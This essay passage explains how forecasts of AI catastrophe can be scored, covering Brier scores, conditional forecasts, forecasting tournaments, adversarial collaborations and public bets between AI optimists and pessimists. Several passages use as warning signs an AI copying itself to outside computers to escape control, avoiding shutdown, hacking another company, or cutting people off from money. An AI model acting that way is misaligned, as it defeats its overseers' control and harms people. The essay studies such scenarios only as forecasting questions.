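Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, average score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes p and announces q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the score is lowest where q equals p. A person who privately gives a disaster a 10 percent chance expects to score 0.09 by saying so and 0.73 by announcing 90 percent to get attention. That person can report 10 percent and still call for precautions, so the argument people sometimes make, that overestimating a danger is the safer mistake, is not a reason to exaggerate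 the probability.

*2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36. It also lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single person by then. That forecast gets only a verdict of "mostly false", because Musk gave no number and AI was better than people at some things and worse at others. The Ehrlichs gave no number in 1968 either, but their prologue expressed no doubt, so its score is close to 1.

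A 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a median scored on its own reveals nothing about the forecaster's accuracy. Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for AGI, for example, was 2028, and it will score 0.25 at the end of that year. Comparing it with a rival forecast is more informative. If a sceptic gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving by then, its arrival would favour Kokotajlo by a likelihood ratio of 10, and its absence would favour the sceptic by 1.9. Probabilities for several dates also help. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. If it arrives in 2032, those forecasts will score 0.36 and 0.04.

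Many warnings use a word instead of a numerical probability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought "we expect" in Anthropic's statements about powerful AI sounded like more than 50 percent, and "could" like perhaps more than 25 percent. Other readers might take "could" to mean 1 percent.

The responses to Jacob Coxon's post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) vary in the same way. Evan Hubinger gave both a probability and a time limit, more than 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, but Zeteo reports no time limit. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probabilities for "literal extinction", which is an honest answer but can't be scored. Hubinger's forecast can be scored in 2036, but if humanity survives, we can only say that his score is at least 0.01,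 because he said "more than" 10 percent.

### Conditional forecasts that become void

A scorer can grade a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. Otherwise, the forecast earns neither credit nor blame.

A conditional forecast is void if its condition is never met, whereas elementary logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. If scorers followed the logical rule, anybody could build a perfect record by making forecasts conditional on events that never happen. A void forecast is not evidence of foresight or of a false alarm.

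Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence is pending rather than void, because it has no deadline. A version limited to superintelligence built by 2040 would become void in 2041 if nobody had built one.

Forecasters are easier to score if they also give a probability that the condition in their warning will be met. Someone might put a 40 percent chance on superintelligence by 2040 and a 75 percent chance on extinction if it comes. If it doesn't come, the 75 percent forecast is void, but the 40 percent forecast scores 0.16. A forecaster who kept predicting that the dangerous system was about to arrive would build up a poor record, even if every warning about its effects stayed void.

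Another method is to ask for two forecasts, one if the condition is met and one if it isn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses such pairs in a public series of questions. Forecasters estimate the probability that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then estimate it again with and without each of four earlier warning signs. Once a warning sign occurs or fails to occur, one forecast in its pair becomes void and the other remains open for scoring. The series closes in July 2100, so most participants will never learn their scores.

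### How little survival teaches

Suppose a pessimist gives a catastrophe by the end of 2030 a 50 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 1 percent. Their probabilities for no catastrophe are then 0.50 and 0.99, so if none happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.99, or about 0.51. An onlooker who had thought them equally likely to be right should lower the odds on the pessimist from even to about 1 to 2, which is a real change but far from a refutation.

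If the pessimist had said 10 percent, the ratio would be 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Even odds would become 10 to 11, and the onlooker's confidence in the pessimist would fall from 50 percent to 48. At that rate it would take about 15 safe periods in a row to bring the odds down to 1 to 4.

The answer to Stewart Brand's question about how many years must pass therefore depends on the forecast. A forecaster who says doom is nearly certain within five years has to explain after five years why it didn't happen. One who gives doom a 10 percent chance can reasonably stay worried for life, and critics will have to look for other evidence.

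### Signs that come earlier

The best evidence is usually an event that should come before the catastrophe if the pessimist is right. Suppose the pessimist gives an 80 percent chance that by 2028 an AI will copy itself to outside computers to escape control, and the sceptic gives 20 percent. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4, and an onlooker who started at even odds should favour the pessimist 4 to 1. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.20/0.80 = 1/4, and the onlooker should favour the sceptic 4 to 1. Either result shifts the onlooker's odds more than surviving 2030 does.

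The onlooker's estimate of the risk changes too. An onlooker who considers a 50 percent view and a 1 percent view equally likely to be right would put the risk at about 26 percent. Seeing the sign would raise that estimate to about 40 percent, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 11 percent.

A sign is useful only if the two sides give it different probabilities. Greenblatt wrote that the ideal earlier prediction would be one that Anthropic expected to come true and he did not. If both sides give an event an 80 percent chance, the ratio is 1 and the event favors neither side, however alarming it is. Multiplying the ratios of several signs also requires the signs to be fairly independent. Two independent signs as strong as the one above would shift the odds sixteenfold, but if an AI that copies itself will nearly always hack as well, seeing both is only slightly stronger evidence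 than seeing one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that nobody can check forecasters' accuracy on AGI itself in time to be useful, so it recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away.

### Three obstacles

When a warning is conditional, people may disagree about whether its condition has been met, as with the arrival of "superintelligence" or the absence of a "substantial" slowdown. Question writers usually replace the vague term with a published measurement or a named judge, but the question then matches what people fear less closely. For example, one tournament question depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. This is easy to check, but it makes the answer depend partly on Bostrom.

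A warning can also change its own outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton described such self-defeating predictions in 1936. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the idea, workers organised and bargained for better terms, and this slowed the process Marx had predicted. Computer scientists now use the term "performative prediction" for any forecast that influences what it predicts. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically, as a search for a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it.

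Sometimes a forecast can remain accurate even though announcing it changes the risk. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40 percent if nobody says anything, and falls by 3 percentage points for every 10 points in the announced probability. A forecaster who announces 40 percent lowers the risk to 28 percent, so the forecast is too high. The stable forecast r satisfies r = 0.40 − 0.3r, which gives about 31 percent.

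Suppose a government acts only on warnings above 20 percent, and by acting cuts the risk from 30 percent to 5. Any forecast above 20 percent makes the true risk 5 percent, and any forecast of 20 percent or less leaves it at 30, so no single number can be right. The forecaster can still be accurate by giving two conditional forecasts, 30 percent if the government does nothing and 5 percent if it acts. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. The other is a claim about what would have happened, which people can test only indirectly, as they would any claim that an action prevented harm.

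Forecasts of extinction are hard to score because nobody would be left to score them if they came true. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)², for the event happening, plus (1 − p)q², for it not happening. If no one can record the first term, a forecaster who cares only about the score will announce zero, whatever he or she believes. The surviving record is also biased. Even if the chance of extinction really was 50 percent, a forecast of 50 percent will look too high to everyone able to check it afterwards.

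### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works, has made the most systematic attempts to get around these obstacles. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for forecasting tournaments, observes that debates about the long term tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh competing claims. It proposes continuing to score short-term forecasts while testing other methods for long-term ones.

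*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the tournament in 2022. They first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers later merged the groups, and members debated again and revised their forecasts.

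The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

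Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers also paid participants for predicting what others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Their accuracy shows that they understood the other forecasters, which may or may not mean they have good judgement about the world.

There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An institute employee guessed that the wording mattered less to practised forecasters. The Brier score won't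 show who is right about such small probabilities, because after a safe century a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast a million times lower scores almost 0.

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

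| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each figure as a single forecast, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of 3.7.

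The experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster technical change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere. Across all the questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend.

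The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. Knowing who forecasts best therefore doesn't settle the argument about extinction, though 38 questions, many of them about things that rarely change, are a weak test. The results don't support critics who say the worried forecasters discredited themselves, or worried forecasters who say success on AI benchmarks vindicated their estimates of doom.

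More of the questions will be resolved in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and the experts gave 9 percent. If he does, the result would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters only slightly.

Other surveys track opinions more often. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the institute's expert panel returned to a question from its first round a year earlier. Repeating a question makes it harder for panellists to forget what they used to think. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey that covered the main expectations behind AI 2027, from benchmarks for AI research to cyberattacks and loss of control. Respondents already tended to expect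 powerful AI fairly soon and to think the risk high, so the survey is better for testing that outlook than for comparing it with a rival.

### Questions that divide the two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were all experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Their task was to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

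The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. That is much weaker than the invented sign above, partly because people who expected an answer to bring their forecasts together would logically have moved closer already.

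The institute also gives an example of a question that would be good for one person. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent might name an event with a 20 percent chance that would cut their estimate to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). Learning whether such an event happened would be between a twentieth and a tenth as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

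Much of the disagreement was about questions that can't be settled by 2030. The sceptics didn't expect AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group expected it in 2045. The two groups were fairly close on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent.

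Six of the project's worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six explained that politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. If they were right, the warnings were self-defeating, because they had made the predicted outcome less likely. A scorer who later marks down the earlier, higher estimates would then be partly penalizing the warnings for having worked.

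The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes another attempt to find informative questions. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their view of the risk of extinction. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, but its answer would provide only about 6 percent as much information as knowing for certain whether extinction would occur.

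The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if certain warning shots occurred, such as an AI system cutting off a large part of a country's population from their money or the internet. A reader objected that a frightening incident might push governments to act and so reduce the danger. Both effects are plausible, so it is hard to decide in advance whether a warning shot should raise or lower estimates of the risk.

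The break-in at Hugging Face is also hard to score against the 2023 question. METR reported dangerous behaviour by AI agents, but hacking another company is not quite the same as copying oneself or avoiding shutdown. Each camp could argue that the question's wording favours its own reading.

### Wagers with stated terms

Two people who bet on a prediction must agree on its wording before either knows the result. Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so, as Bryan Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, "The optimist prepays the pessimist." Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. According to *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if there are still biological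 humans on the Earth's surface then.

These terms settle almost every dispute about the outcome, but they show much less about what Yudkowsky believes, because the bet works like a loan. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, and Caplan wrote that he saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. A bank loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended, so anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, whether he thinks the chance of doom is 1 percent or 99 percent.

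*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a larger bet. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Greg Colbourn supports, and Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That is equivalent to an interest rate of about 21 percent a year above inflation. Colbourn told critics that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that his main motive was to show he was serious. One commenter objected that people who bet for publicity make bets a worse guide to belief. That seems right, though Colbourn has still agreed to pay if he is wrong, which most people who warn of doom have not.

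Either side can collect on a bet about an event that would come before the predicted catastrophe. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered such a bet before they accused Yudkowsky and Soares of making unfalsifiable claims. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* records that they offered even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur by January 2026. The milestones included a score over 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a score over 90 percent on MATH, and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. Few forecasters in this dispute have conceded as promptly as Barnett, who did so in 2023, almost three years before the deadline, because he thought he would very probably lose and that any win would rest on a technicality.

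The largest wager, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), is about economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that by the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise within a single year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. These stakes break even at a 20 percent chance of such growth, so the bet suggests that MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower.

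The bettors tried to close every loophole. They named the official statistics they would use, and they measure growth from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession can't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for a later estimate, and a neutral arbiter will settle any dispute. The bet makes no exception for a deliberate slowdown, so MacAskill's side loses if governments halt AI development, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecast would become void.

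In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet running to 2044 against Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the economy but hasn't decided whether the result will be very good or very bad. The bet can't show whether AI is dangerous, because someone who expects AI to make everyone rich would take the same side as someone who expects it to grow explosively and then kill people.

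### Seven statements compared

The table sorts seven statements from the population and AI disputes by what a scorer could do with them.

| Statement | Kind | Can anyone score it? | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Population Bomb*, prologue (1968) | Dated forecast | Yes, and it failed | End of the 1970s | Famine deaths and the world death rate |
| The Ehrlichs' scenarios (1968) | Scenarios | No, because they came with a disclaimer and no probabilities | Never | None, though readers can compare the details with events |
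| GPT-2 announcement (2019) | Precautionary decision | Not as a forecast, but people can judge the decision | At any time | What OpenAI knew in February 2019, and what the delay cost |
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Scenario, with dated forecasts beside it | The forecasts, yes; the story, no | End of 2027 for the story's pace; end of 2028 and 2031 for Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians | Whether AI matches top experts at virtually all mental work, compared with what rival forecasters expected |
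| AI Futures Project's forecast (August 2026) | Dated forecast with a condition | Yes, unless a deliberate slowdown makes it void | From about 2028; January 2030 for Halstead's 60 percent | Whether a leading company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI, and whether anyone slowed AI down |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" (2025) | Conditional warning | Not yet | After somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's | Decades of survival alongside it would refute the claim; nobody could record its success |
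| Coxon's "could kill us all" (2026) | Report of other people's beliefs | As a report, yes; as a forecast of extinction, no | Now | A confidential survey of the people building AI |
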